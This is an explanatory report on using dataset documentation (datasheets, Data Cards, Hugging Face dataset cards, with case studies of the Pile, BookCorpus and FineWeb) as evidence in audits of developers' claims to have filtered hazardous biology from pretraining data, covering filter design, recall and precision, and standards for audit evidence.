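# Dataset documentation as evidence in audits of hazardous-data filtering

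## What an audit of hazard filtering needs to know

A pretraining corpus is the large body of text or other data on which a developer first trains an AI model. A language model's corpus is mostly web pages, along with books, scientific papers and computer code, and the model gets most of its factual knowledge from it. Some of these documents could help a person build a weapon, and developers worry most about biology. Some developers say they remove such material before training, using a procedure called a hazard filter. A filtering claim is a developer's statement that it removed a named kind of material.

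Outsiders have good reasons to check such claims but few ways to do it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for third-party audits of AI companies, reports that at the end of 2025 most outside evaluators could only query a finished model. Few ever see a corpus, so an auditor tends to start from the dataset's documentation, meaning whatever its makers have written down about where the data came from and what they did to it. How much the auditor can learn from this documentation depends on how a filter works and how it can fail.

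### How a hazard filter works

Researchers have built and tested hazard filters for text and for biological sequences. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes filtering as a common way to keep dual-use capabilities, which have both peaceful and harmful applications, out of a model. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical design for text, aimed at biology.

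Their filter begins with a blocklist, a list of terms such as "pathogen" that tend to occur in hazardous documents. Software searches every document in the corpus for these terms. Documents with few or none of them go directly into the retained set, the documents that the developer keeps. About 92% of the team's pretraining documents passed at this point. The search takes little compute, but it is crude, because plenty of harmless medical and veterinary text mentions pathogens. Documents with several listed terms can therefore go on to a classifier, a small neural network that the team trained on some 198,000 labelled examples. The classifier returns a probability that the document contains the unwanted content. If the probability exceeds a threshold chosen in advance, the document goes into the removed set; otherwise it joins the retained set.

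Setting the threshold takes most of the judgement. A lower threshold catches more hazardous documents but also removes more harmless ones. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately erred towards removing too much, and for their strongest filter they dropped the classifier and removed everything the blocklist flagged. Another developer could run the same software with a high threshold, remove almost no data, and describe the result in the same words.

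### Five questions about a filtering claim

The statement "We removed weapons-relevant biology from our training data" contains several assertions. An auditor has to assess each one separately, because any of them can be false while the others are true.

An auditor first needs to know the filtering rule, which includes the definition of "hazardous", the blocklist, the classifier itself, the threshold and the unit of removal. The definition matters because a filter may target something other than the hazard itself. O'Brien and colleagues targeted "proxy" knowledge, biology that is related to biological threats but safe enough for a public test, and a filter for that knowledge may or may not catch actual weapons instructions. The unit matters because some filters remove less than a whole document. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), for instance, concerns the filtering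 of individual tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads, so a count of removals there is not comparable to a count of removed documents. Written descriptions of a rule can also be ambiguous. *Deep Ignorance* states in one sentence that a document goes to the classifier if it contains two or more listed terms, and in another that it needs more than two, so a reader cannot tell what happened to a document with exactly two. An auditor would look for the answer in the team's published code.

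Auditors also need to know which data the rule ran on. Developers usually train in stages and change the data between them. O'Brien and colleagues trained on 500 billion tokens of general web text, then on 50 billion tokens with a larger share of instructive and specialised material, and they used a different filter in each stage for one of their models. A developer that filtered only the first stage could still say, loosely, that it had filtered its pretraining data, although specialised text is more concentrated in the second. A list of every data source at every stage, with the filter applied to each, would show what the filtering covered.

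Execution is whether the filter ran on every file it should have covered. Large processing jobs can crash, skip damaged files or restart in the wrong place. The evidence is a set of logs with counts for each file: documents in, documents sent to the classifier, documents removed and documents kept. The counts should add up, and an auditor can check this without reading any documents.

None of this shows the filter's effect, meaning what it caught, what it missed and what it removed by mistake. Counts are not enough to determine that, so someone has to read and judge samples of both the removed and the retained documents.

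Finally, auditors need to know whether the model was trained on the filter's output. A developer may hold several copies of a corpus, made at different dates, and the training job may have read an unfiltered one. Auditors can check this with hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from files that change if the files change. If the developer records the hashes of the retained set when the filter writes it, and the training system records the hashes of the files it reads, the two lists should match. The match is only as reliable as the logging, since a developer that controls both lists could make them match. It also covers only the model whose training the logs describe. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls it an "abstraction error" to examine one system correctly and then draw a conclusion about the whole company, which may run many models at once.

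All five questions concern data, so an auditor could have perfect answers to them and still not know whether the filtered model lacks a dangerous ability. For example, the developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left viral genomes out of its training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* points out that nobody knows how the model would have performed without the filtering. To find out, a developer has to train a second model on the unfiltered corpus. O'Brien and colleagues did this at a modest scale, but it would be very expensive for a leading commercial model.

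### A corpus of one billion documents

Suppose that a corpus holds 1 billion documents and that 100,000 of them, or one in 10,000, are hazardous. A filter removes 2 million documents, of which 95,000 are hazardous. Two ratios describe how well it did. Recall is the share of the hazardous documents that the filter removes:

recall = 95,000 / 100,000 = 95%

Precision is the share of the removed documents that are hazardous:

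precision = 95,000 / 2,000,000 = 4.75%

The filter is fairly accurate despite its very low precision. It wrongly removed 1,905,000 of 999.9 million harmless documents, about one in 525. Because hazardous documents are so rare, even a small error rate on harmless text removes far more harmless documents than hazardous ones. A developer that can spare 0.2% of its corpus may find this loss acceptable. The auditor should be concerned about the 5,000 hazardous documents that remain.

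Now suppose that the developer publishes one figure, "2 million documents removed". A much worse filter would produce the same figure.

| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Documents removed | 2,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Hazardous documents removed | 95,000 | 50,000 |
| Recall | 95% | 50% |
| Precision | 4.75% | 2.5% |
| Hazardous documents remaining | 5,000 | 50,000 |

Filter B leaves ten times as much hazardous material in the corpus as Filter A, but the published figure is the same for both. A filter that removed 2 million cooking recipes would also produce that figure.

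Even if a developer publishes a filter's precision, an auditor cannot calculate its recall, the share of the corpus's hazardous documents that it removed. Suppose a filter removed 2 million documents, and an auditor finds from a random sample that 4.75% of them are hazardous. The filter then caught about 95,000 hazardous documents. Its recall is 95% if the corpus originally held 100,000 hazardous documents, but 50% if it held 190,000. To estimate recall, the auditor also needs the number of hazardous documents in the retained set, which can only be estimated by sampling that set. A developer may instead report the recall that its classifier achieved on a labelled test set. That figure applies to the corpus only if the corpus's hazardous documents resemble those in the test set, and the ones a filter misses are likely to look unusual.

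### What makes evidence good enough

Financial auditors have long had to decide how much to trust records that the audited company wrote itself. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of listed companies. Its standard *AS 1105* defines the quality of evidence by its relevance and reliability.

Evidence is relevant to the extent that it bears on the particular assertion being tested. Its relevance depends partly on whether the auditor is looking for overstatement or understatement. In an audit of filtering, reading the removed documents can reveal harmless ones that the filter took out by mistake, but it cannot reveal hazardous ones that the filter missed. Relevance also depends on timing and level of detail. For example, a log from March is weak evidence about a corpus to which the developer added data in May.

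The reliability of evidence depends on its nature, its source and how the auditor obtained it. Under the standard, evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is generally more reliable than evidence from inside it, evidence the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly, and original documents are more reliable than copies. Asking the company's staff is never enough on its own to show that a control works.

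A filtering audit is more like a review of a government programme than a check of accounts, since the question is whether a procedure did what its owner says. *Government Auditing Standards* (2024), issued by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), covers reviews of that type. Under the evidence rules in GAO's *Requirements*, validity is one of three properties that evidence must have, meaning that it must represent what it purports to represent. The rules also state that a large volume of evidence does not make up for poor quality. For example, fifty pages on a filter's design would not make up for the lack of any measurement of what the filter missed.

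These principles suggest three grades of evidence for filtering claims. The lowest is the developer's own description, such as a statement in a report that the company filtered its data for dangerous biology. The next is a claim specific enough for an outsider with access to prove wrong, such as "We ran this blocklist and this classifier, with a threshold of 0.5, on the files with these hashes, and removed 2,000,000 documents." Such a claim deserves somewhat more trust even before anyone tests it, because the developer risks being proved wrong. The highest grade is a result that an outsider has reproduced, either by running the filter again on the same input, which the PCAOB calls "reperformance", or by drawing and labelling a fresh sample.

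A grade applies to an answer, not to the claim as a whole. If an auditor reruns Filter B and gets the same 2 million documents, the auditor has reproduced the execution, but the recall is still 50%.

The scale in *Frontier AI Auditing* has four levels and covers whole companies, but it progresses in a similar way. At the lowest level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. They receive attestations about training but no training data, and according to the paper they cannot detect a gap between documentation and practice. The second level adds samples of the training data, and the third gives full access to it. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* judged that only the lowest level was achievable immediately and that the third would be achievable in early 2027 at the earliest. An auditor examining a filtering claim today should therefore expect to work mainly with descriptions.

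In August 2026 the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, whose standards many countries adopt, proposed a stricter definition of audit evidence, which IAASB (2026) presents as a response to the digital environment. According to the summary in AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), a consultation paper from the Australian board, information would become audit evidence only after the auditor has applied audit procedures to it. The proposal is a draft and concerns financial audits, but by the same logic, a dataset's documentation would not count as evidence until somebody had tested it.

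### How documentation fails

When auditors rely on information produced by the company they are auditing, the PCAOB requires them to test whether it is complete and accurate, and to judge whether it is precise and detailed enough for the purpose. Dataset documentation can be incomplete, inaccurate, or not precise or detailed enough.

The documentation may omit information the audit needs, such as a threshold or any mention of the second stage of training. Omissions are the easiest failure to find because anyone with a list of the expected items can check for them, and software can do much of this work.

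The documentation may be false. For example, it might list 2 million removed documents when the filtering job crashed partway through and removed only 1.2 million. This can happen without dishonesty if the developer describes the filter it planned instead of the one that ran. Unless the documentation contradicts itself, an auditor needs the data or the logs to find such an error.

An entry may also be true but uninformative, like the figure of 2 million in the example above. This failure is the hardest to notice because the entry is present and passes every accuracy check. An auditor can test for it by asking whether the developer could have written the same sentence about a filter that did not work. If so, the sentence should hardly change the auditor's opinion of the filter, even if it has been carefully verified.

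Most designers of the common documentation formats wanted to help others choose and use datasets. They did not promise audit evidence, so it would be unfair to blame them for all of the formats' shortcomings in that role. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2020) was written for dataset creators and users, and it states that datasheets are "not intended to serve as verification or proof" of what a dataset contains. Datasheets were not intended for tracking provenance either. MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification*, which defines a machine-readable format, lists its aims as making datasets easier to find, move between software tools and reproduce, and supporting responsible AI.

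*Data Cards* (Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson, 2022) comes closest to an auditor's concerns. Its main aim is also to inform decisions about data, but it adds that transparency documents must be open to evaluation by third parties, and it warns that too much disclosure can help adversaries. This risk is real for hazard filters. In the example, one document in 10,000 is hazardous across the whole corpus, compared with one in 21 in the removed set, so a public list of removed documents would spare a malicious reader most of the search. An auditor may still need that list, but it should not be included in a format designed for publication.

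## Datasheets for datasets

In electronics, every component comes with a datasheet that lists its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Gebru and colleagues proposed the same for datasets in a March 2018 draft and published a journal version in 2021. Under their proposal, a dataset's creators answer a set of questions about it in prose. Microsoft, Google and IBM began trials of datasheets with their own product teams. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that no training dataset enter a registry without a datasheet.

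A dataset's datasheet is often harder to verify in an audit than an electronic component's. As Gebru and colleagues explain in their 2020 version, datasheets for components complement international standards for manufacturing and testing, and an engineer who doubts a datasheet can measure the part. No such standards bind dataset creators, and someone who doubts their answers often cannot obtain the data.

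A datasheet's questions fall into seven groups: motivation, composition, collection process, preprocessing/cleaning/labelling, uses, distribution and maintenance. Gebru and colleagues revised them over about two years, partly by testing them with product teams at two large US technology companies. On lawyers' advice, they replaced questions about legal compliance with questions of fact. This helps auditors because statements of fact are easier to test than legal judgements.

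### The questions that bear on filtering

The group on preprocessing, cleaning and labelling contains three questions and an invitation to add comments.

Creators first state whether they did any preprocessing, cleaning or labelling, and describe it if so. Hazard filtering falls under this question because the examples include "removal of instances", where an instance is one item in the dataset, such as a document. Gebru and colleagues worded their questions to discourage yes/no answers but set no minimum level of detail. Creators could therefore answer with a page giving the blocklist, the threshold and the counts, or with just "We removed documents about dangerous biology."

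In the next answer, the creators state whether they saved the raw data and, if so, link to it. Gebru and colleagues included this question to support unanticipated future uses. An auditor needs the raw data, which is the filter's input, to rerun the filter or count what it removed. But the raw data for a hazard filter includes the hazardous documents, so a developer may have good reason to keep it without publishing a link.

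The last question is whether the preprocessing software is available. Code can resolve ambiguities in a written description, but it may leave out the settings the developer ran it with. Even so, the questions about raw data and software are probably the most valuable in the datasheet for an auditor, because having both makes it possible to reproduce the filtering.

In answering the composition questions, creators also give the total number of instances and state whether the dataset is complete or a sample from a larger set. If the sample is unrepresentative, they explain why, for example because instances were withheld. Another question covers information missing from individual instances, which could include passages deleted by a filter that keeps the rest of the document. The instructions exclude "intentionally removed information" but give redacted text as an example of what to include,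 so a creator could reasonably report such a filter or leave it out.

The content questions cover material that is confidential, personally sensitive, or offensive or frightening to view, but not dangerous knowledge. Instructions for growing a pathogen can be public, impersonal and neutrally worded, so a creator could truthfully answer "no" to all of these questions about a corpus full of such instructions. The closest question is in the distribution group, where creators state whether export controls or other regulations apply to the dataset or to individual instances.

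The table sets these questions against what an auditor needs to know about a filter.

| Audit question | Nearest datasheet questions | What a good answer provides | What no question requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification: what was the rule? | Description of preprocessing; software | The rule in words, perhaps the code | Definition of the hazard, threshold, unit of removal |
| Scope: which data did it run on? | Complete set or sample; raw data | The larger set behind the dataset | The filter used on each source and at each training stage |
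| Execution: did it run? | Number of instances | The size of the final dataset | Counts before and after filtering, logs |
| Effect: what did it catch and miss? | Errors and noise | Problems the creators know about | Recall, precision, error rates from samples |
| Link: was the model trained on the output? | Past uses; older versions | Names of models trained on the dataset | File hashes, the version each model used |

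The lack of any request for error rates is surprising, because the collection group asks creators how they validated their collection procedures. If Gebru and colleagues had added the same few words to the preprocessing group, creators who reported a filter would have had to explain how they knew it worked. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) points out that the maintenance group's questions cover support and upkeep but not the security of the dataset specifically. An auditor who wants to know whether anyone altered the files after filtering will usually have to look elsewhere.

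### Optional questions, written by hand

Gebru and colleagues state that the datasheet questions are "not intended to be prescriptive". Dataset creators can change them and should skip any that do not apply. The paper says, for example, that some questions suit academics who release datasets publicly but are less relevant to product teams that build internal datasets for proprietary models. This is awkward for audits because a commercial developer's filtering claim normally concerns an internal dataset.

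Because answers are optional, an auditor cannot tell whether a blank means the creators thought the question irrelevant, did not know the answer, or preferred not to give it. When Gebru and colleagues wrote an example datasheet for somebody else's dataset, they marked some answers as unknown to them, which is much more useful than a blank.

*Datasheets for Datasets* also opposes automation, arguing that software which fills in the answers would defeat its main aim for creators, which is careful reflection. This is sensible for questions about purpose or foreseeable harm, but less convincing for the number of documents a filter removed, which the filtering program can record exactly and a person may copy wrongly or remember from an earlier run. *Dataset Context(ualisation) in Documentation* (2026), whose authors used datasheet templates themselves, recommends a balance between free text and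 interoperability. For a hazard filter, this could mean that people write down the reasons for the rule and software records the numbers. Machine-readable formats such as Croissant make the recording easier.

### The Pile

The Pile is an 825 GiB text corpus that the research group EleutherAI compiled for training language models. *Datasheet for the Pile* (Biderman, Bicheno and Gao, 2022) describes its 22 sources and answers many of the datasheet questions separately for each one, which helps an auditor establish the scope of a filter. The sources relevant to biology include biomedical articles from PubMed Central, abstracts from PubMed and descriptions of research grants from the US National Institutes of Health. A claim to have filtered the Pile for biology would be doubtful if the filter had run only on its web pages.

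Biderman and colleagues write in the datasheet that the corpus is too large for anyone to search every text and confirm "that it is what it purports to be". They also warn that their document does not replace datasheets for the original sources, which may have different properties. To learn what a source's owner removed before EleutherAI obtained the data, an auditor would also need that owner's documentation.

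Reading a random sample takes much less work than checking every text, but it often misses rare material. If one document in 10,000 is hazardous, a sample of 1,000 will contain no hazardous documents about nine times in ten. A creator could truthfully report that a careful reading of 1,000 documents had found nothing, but an auditor should treat that as weak evidence that the whole dataset is free of hazardous material.

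Biderman and colleagues name several models trained on the Pile, including GPT-Neo and GPT-J, but note that other developers trained on custom subsets. "Trained on the Pile" can therefore refer to different data for different models. In the entries for BookCorpus2 and Ubuntu IRC, the passage on earlier uses refers to a different source, Pile-CC, apparently because someone copied a sentence and did not change it. This mistake is harmless, but handwritten answers about a filter could contain the same kind of mistake.

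### BookCorpus, documented after the fact

BookCorpus is a collection of free e-books from the website Smashwords. Google used it to train BERT and OpenAI used it for its GPT models, although BookCorpus's creators had documented it with only a short paragraph and six summary statistics. They wrote in the paragraph that they had kept only books of more than 20,000 words, to filter out shorter and possibly noisier stories.

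Bandy and Vincent (2021), in *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*, wrote the missing datasheet as outsiders. The official download had closed, but they obtained the files through a security flaw on the creators' website, which they reported. They worked through all of Gebru and colleagues' questions and added some of their own. To find duplicates, they compared file names, then used a standard program to check whether files with matching names had identical text. They also collected the catalogue entries of 411,826 Smashwords books to compare the sample with the whole site.

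| What the creators reported | What Bandy and Vincent found |
|---|---|
| 11,038 books | At most 7,185 different books; 2,930 of them appeared more than once |
| Only books of more than 20,000 words | 655 files under 20,000 words, 291 of them under 10,000; 98 empty files |
| 984,846,357 words | The same total in the files of separate sentences, but 811,601,031 words in the individual book files |

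The creators' word and sentence counts were exactly correct, but 3,853 of the 11,038 books were extra copies. An auditor who checked only the totals would have missed them.

The 20,000-word rule is easier to check than a hazard filter, because anyone with the files can count words without judging what a document means. Even so, the files do not show why the data does not follow the rule. Bandy and Vincent think that many files lost part of their text, and that the creators may have emptied some files later. They also suspect that the 20,000-word cutoff came from a search option on Smashwords, in which case the creators may never have counted the words themselves. The raw data could help settle this, but the datasheet gives "Unknown" as the answer to whether anyone kept it. The original cleaning software is not available. Bandy and Vincent could see that someone had removed introductory and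 closing text from some books, but the creators had not described the steps.

Years later, researchers can still recover facts such as duplicates, lengths and word counts from a dataset's files, but other facts are lost unless someone records them at the time. Bandy and Vincent could not establish who had collected the books, or when. They also could not be sure that they had the same version that other researchers had used to train models such as BERT, although the matching totals made it likely that their copy was close to the original.

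Their answer to the question about offensive content shows that a creator can provide much more than the description it requires. They searched the corpus for words on a public list of obscenities and found matches in 537,878 distinct sentences. They then read a random sample, which ranged from mild swearing to hateful slurs, and warned that a sentence containing a listed word is not necessarily offensive. Documentation for a hazard filter could similarly report how many documents the blocklist flagged and how many in a sample of them were actually hazardous.

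The retrospective datasheet has errors of its own. Bandy and Vincent estimate that about 3,490 authors contributed to BookCorpus, but their printed formula uses 7,815 books instead of 7,185. The correct number gives an estimate of about 3,210. They also give the number of books that are no longer free as 438 in one place and 406 in another. Readers can correct the first error because the datasheet shows the calculation. An auditor should likewise want a filter's documentation to include the counts behind every percentage.

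### How well creators answer

Most research on the quality of dataset documentation measures whether it covers a topic, which is easier to measure than whether it is true. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) examined datasets in public repositories and found that 92% had a description of their instances and 90% listed the number of instances. Almost none had information on ethical review, and none had information on how their creators managed older versions, any of which a developer may have used for training.

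Dataset creators seem to document their data more thoroughly when a publisher expects it. *On the Readiness of Scientific Data for a Fair and Transparent Use* (2024) compared papers in data journals with 232 dataset papers from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference whose datasets track has encouraged datasheets and similar frameworks since 2021. About 54% of the NeurIPS papers described a maintenance policy, compared with 0.4% of the journal papers, and 65% described limits on how far the data generalises, compared with 8%. The two groups of authors differ in other ways, so the conference's policy may explain only part of the gap.

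Bhardwaj and colleagues (2024) assessed dataset documentation at NeurIPS with a rubric based on data curation, the discipline of selecting and maintaining data for reuse. *From Reflection to Repair* (Reynolds-Cuéllar, Wong-Villacres and colleagues, 2026) reports that both this study and another on the hosting site Hugging Face found that completeness varied widely. Creators described the structure and function of their data in far more detail than its social or ethical context.

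Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2025) argue in *Datasheets Aren't Enough* that datasheets can become a formality, because their open-ended questions have no scoring criteria, which leaves each reader to judge quality, and conference reviewers often lack the time or guidance to interpret the answers. They propose DataRubrics as an alternative, which scores a dataset on ten dimensions, including its sources, quality assurance and reproducibility. They scored 100 NeurIPS submissions by hand and used language models to score papers from a range of conferences.

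Their criticism applies directly to filtering. A rubric that gave no credit for "we removed harmful content" and full credit for a rule with a threshold, counts and measured error rates would make vague answers easy to spot. But the language models in their study read papers about datasets, so a developer that described an excellent filter and never ran it could get a high score. An auditor would still have to examine the data.

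### The case for writing one anyway

Gebru and colleagues' best argument for datasheets is that the questions can help a dataset's creators, whether or not anyone reads the answers. They recommend that creators read the questions before collecting any data, so that they notice problems while they can still change their plans. A team that sees the question about raw data in time may keep a copy of that data, and one that sees the question about software may tidy up and save its code. Both steps would make a later audit easier, even if the finished datasheet were mediocre.

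There is limited evidence that datasheets improve dataset creators' thinking or the datasets themselves. Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues reviewed 59 publications on dataset documentation, which together proposed 51 tools. They found that the original proposals for tools meant to encourage reflection, including datasheets, came without evidence of either improvement. Later studies supplied some evidence for the more widely adopted tools. Thirty of the 51 proposals did not mention involving the people affected, such as future users, in the design, and only two described building their input into the tool.

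The review also notes the practical problem that many tools rely on one person to supply information scattered across an institution. In a large company, the employee who writes the datasheet may not be the engineer who ran the filter, and may have to rely on a plan or a colleague's memory. The employee's reflection does little to make the engineer's records more accurate.

An auditor can partly check whether a datasheet influenced the work by looking at its revision history. If the team drafted its answers before the filter ran and updated them afterwards, the datasheet may have shaped what the team kept, and differences between the drafts can show where the plan changed. If someone wrote the whole datasheet in the week before release, they were recalling the filtering after the fact, and the auditor should look for logs made while it was happening.

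## Data cards and Hugging Face dataset cards

Participants in studies by Pushkarna and colleagues at Google complained that documents meant to make datasets transparent were opaque, because the language was dense and assumed too much background. The researchers' alternative is the Data Card, a structured summary that people with different expertise can read to different depths. They developed it over 24 months with 12 Google teams, creating 22 cards for datasets of images, text, audio and other data.

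A "dataset card" is simpler than a data card. It is the page of text that appears with a dataset on Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and datasets. For a public corpus, it is likely to be the first document an auditor opens.

### Who reads a Data Card

Pushkarna and colleagues divide the people around a dataset into producers, agents and users. Producers make the dataset and write its card. Agents read the card and decide whether or how anyone should use the data. They include lawyers, policy experts and reviewers who may never open the dataset. Users use the finished products, and the card is not meant for them. Auditors are agents, and Pushkarna and colleagues list audits among the tasks a card can support.

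To serve such different agents, producers answer questions on each topic at three levels of detail. "Telescope" questions have short answers that work for any dataset, such as a yes or a ticked box. "Periscope" questions cover the particulars of this dataset, often in numbers or tables, and "microscope" questions cover the reasoning behind people's decisions. For a hazard filter, the telescope answer might be that the producers removed dangerous biology. The periscope answer might be a count of removed documents for each source, and the microscope answer might explain why the producers set the threshold at 0.5.

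The teams found telescope questions the easiest to answer, but the answers were of little use. Microscope questions were the hardest, because people had to put into words what they knew only implicitly. Pushkarna and colleagues recommend automating many periscope answers, since software is often more precise than a person, so Data Cards leave more room for automation than datasheets do. However, their readers objected to automating answers that contain assumptions or reasons.

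### The fields on filtering

Google Research's *The Data Cards Playbook* contains the full template. Several of its fields could hold information about a hazard filter.

| Field | What the producer enters |
|---|---|
| "Data Selection", "Data Inclusion", "Data Exclusion" | The criteria, separately for each source or collection method |
| "Transformation(s) Applied" | Ticks against eight kinds of processing, or "Others (Please specify)" |
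| "Library(ies) and Method(s) Used" | The method, the software and the results |
| "Comparative Summary" | Values before and after the transformation |
| "Residual & Other Risk(s)" | Each type of risk, with a description and mitigations |
| "Human Oversight Measure(s)" | A summary in prose |

The exclusion field improves on the datasheet by giving removal criteria their own place and separating them by source. However, the eight kinds of processing include redaction and the cleaning of missing values but not the removal of whole documents. One producer might therefore describe a hazard filter under "Data Exclusion", which has no before-and-after comparison, and another might describe the same filter under "Others", which has one.

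The template has no field specifically for what a filter missed. The closest is "Residual & Other Risk(s)", where a dataset producer could report that an estimated 5,000 hazardous documents remain, but could also write only that some harmful content may remain, which is true of almost any filter. The template does have entries for precision and recall, which are the right measures for judging a filter, but it uses them to describe how well a model trained or tested on the dataset performed.

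The Playbook's template does not require producers to support their answers with evidence. It asks for links on exclusion criteria "where available" and for links and metrics on residual risks "where applicable", so producers decide what applies. The template in Pushkarna and colleagues' 2022 paper is stricter. It requires a producer who enters a transformation under "Others" to explain the choice of method, provide charts comparing the data before and after, and link to relevant approvals. An approval would be particularly useful to an auditor because it names someone, other than the author, who looked at the filter. Google Research now describes the Playbook as a historical example that may not reflect current approaches, so an auditor should not assume that a recent card follows either version.

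### What happened when teams filled them in

Many producers ignored the blank template and started from a finished card for a similar dataset. They also deleted questions that seemed irrelevant and wrote "N/A" when unsure of an answer. Reusing a card saved time but led to what Pushkarna and colleagues call "identical but inaccurate responses", and any errors in the first card spread to its copies. A team that filtered two corpora with different thresholds could easily copy the first threshold into the second card. An auditor can look for this by comparing a team's cards, and should treat identical wording as a reason to ask for the logs.

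Google first checked the quality of new data cards by giving each one to two reviewers who did not know the dataset. Their comments were often speculative and hard to act on. Pushkarna and colleagues then gave reviewers five criteria, including accountability and risk, and asked them to rate each card on every criterion from "Poor" to "Outstanding", with evidence for each rating. The comments became more useful. However, the criteria measure how well a card helps readers reach a decision, and a reviewer can apply them without opening the data.

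Even so, a number on a card can prompt reviewers to ask a useful question. One team labelled people in photographs by apparent age range, and its card showed that nearly 40% of the labels were "unknown". The reviewers could not tell whether this was acceptable. When they asked, the team traced the unknown labels to the size of the boxes drawn around people, 30% of which covered less than 1% of the image. It then added a section on box sizes to the card. Counts of the documents removed from each source could prompt similar questions about hazard filtering, such as why a filter had removed nothing from a collection of biomedical papers.

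### The Hugging Face dataset card

On Hugging Face, whoever uploads a dataset also writes its card, a file named README.md. Hugging Face's *Dataset Cards* says each dataset "may be documented" by such a file, so a card is optional. The card starts with a structured header that software can read, followed by prose. The header lists details such as language, size, licence and type of task, which help people search the site. Hugging Face also generates Croissant files automatically for many datasets. Structured fields can still be wrong, and outside audits have found many errors in the licences that hosting sites display. Hugging Face's sample header has no entry for filtering, so any description of it would have to go in the prose.

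In *Reusable Templates and Guides For Documenting Datasets and Models*, McMillan-Major, Osei and colleagues (2021) describe developing a template for the prose from existing templates and revising it after feedback. By 2023 the template had five main sections with 17 subsections. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) reproduces them with a short description of each. An account of a filter would fit best under "Source Data", which covers the source material, "including the data collection process, and data producer". None of the 17 descriptions mentions filtering or removal.

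Some related templates do ask about filtering. The AI Alliance's extended version of the Hugging Face template includes selection criteria and filtering methods. The card guide from GEM, a benchmark for text-generation systems, covers criteria for selecting or filtering data and any search terms the creators used. These prompts make creators less likely to forget to mention a filter, but creators could still give an answer as vague as "we filtered the data for quality and safety."

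### How many cards are complete

Yang and colleagues examined all 24,065 dataset repositories on Hugging Face as of 16 March 2023. Of these, 14,011 had a card, but 6,578 of the cards were empty. The 7,433 repositories with non-empty cards made up 30.9% of the total and received 95.0% of all downloads.

The researchers counted a card as complete if their software found the exact titles of the template's five main sections, each with some content under it. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets with a card, 86.0% had a complete one, compared with 7.9% of those with no downloads. Both figures exclude repositories with no card or an empty one, so complete cards were even rarer among all datasets with no downloads.

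The shortest section in the popular cards was "Considerations for Using the Data", which covers social impact, biases and other limitations. It made up 2.1% of the text, compared with 36.2% for the section describing the dataset and 33.6% for the one describing its structure. Creators who wrote about limitations wrote a reasonable amount, 98 words on average, so the low share comes largely from cards that omitted the section. "Dataset Creation", where an auditor would look for a description of filtering, also received little attention at every level of popularity.

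These figures describe the site in early 2023 and are now mainly of historical interest. The number of datasets was then doubling every 18 weeks, and Hugging Face overhauled its card template in January 2024, according to ABC Center's *About Templates*. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* is more recent, but it counted different items, so comparing the two studies cannot show whether documentation has improved.

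The figures also show only whether a section contains text, because the software counts anything under a heading, including a copied paragraph. Yang and colleagues also had people assess a sample of the cards, and found that comprehensive content strongly shaped their view of a card's quality. These people judged only the documentation, whereas Bandy and Vincent compared documentation with the data for BookCorpus.

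Popularity is a poor substitute for this check. Popular datasets may have fuller cards because well-staffed teams made them or because people prefer well-documented datasets, but neither reason would make the answers accurate.

### The FineWeb card

FineWeb is a corpus of English web text that a team at Hugging Face built for pretraining. According to *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), it contains 15 trillion tokens from 96 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The team also released FineWeb-Edu, a subset of 1.3 trillion tokens chosen for its educational content.

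The version of the card published with the paper lists the source, eight processing steps and one further step for FineWeb-Edu. The table classifies only the card's wording, as either description or testable claim, and its last column shows what the released code and data add.

| Statement on the card | Audit question | Grade of the words alone | Test open to an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source is Common Crawl pages from 2013–2024 | Scope | Testable | Look up documents in the crawls they are said to come from |
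| URL filtering | Specification | Description | Search the retained web addresses for any that the code should block |
| Text extraction with the program Trafilatura | Specification | Description | Extract a sample of pages again and compare the text |
| Language filter using the program FastText | Specification | Description | Compare the retained documents' language scores with the cutoff in the code |
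| Repetition and quality filters from MassiveText, an earlier corpus | Specification | Description | Apply the coded rules to retained documents, all of which should pass |
| Quality filters from C4, another earlier corpus | Specification | Description | The same |
| FineWeb's own filters | Specification | Description | The same |
| Removal of near-duplicates with the MinHash method, in each crawl separately | Specification, scope | Testable | Search one crawl for near-identical documents |
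| Reformatting of personal information | Specification | Description | Search for details that the code should have changed |
| Educational filter, for FineWeb-Edu only | Specification, scope | Description | Run the filter again on a sample of FineWeb |

All ten statements describe the rules or the data they applied to. None gives the number of documents before and after a step, an error rate or a file hash, so the list provides no evidence of whether the rules were carried out, what effect they had, or whether a particular model was trained on the resulting data. Judged on this list alone, FineWeb would look little better than a corpus with a good datasheet.

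Hugging Face's team processed the whole corpus with datatrove, a software library that it wrote and published. The team's report, *FineWeb*, directs readers to the exact scripts in that library, so an outsider can read the thresholds there instead of relying on the card's summary. Common Crawl is also public, which gives the outsider both the input and the program, which BookCorpus's auditors lacked.

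With these, an auditor could reprocess one crawl and compare the result with the released files. A match would raise the evidence on execution to the highest grade, at least for that crawl. A small sample of files would be enough to test the earlier steps, which treat each document separately, but testing the removal of duplicates requires the whole crawl because that step compares documents across it. Few auditors could repeat all 96 crawls, since the original job ran on thousands of processor cores.

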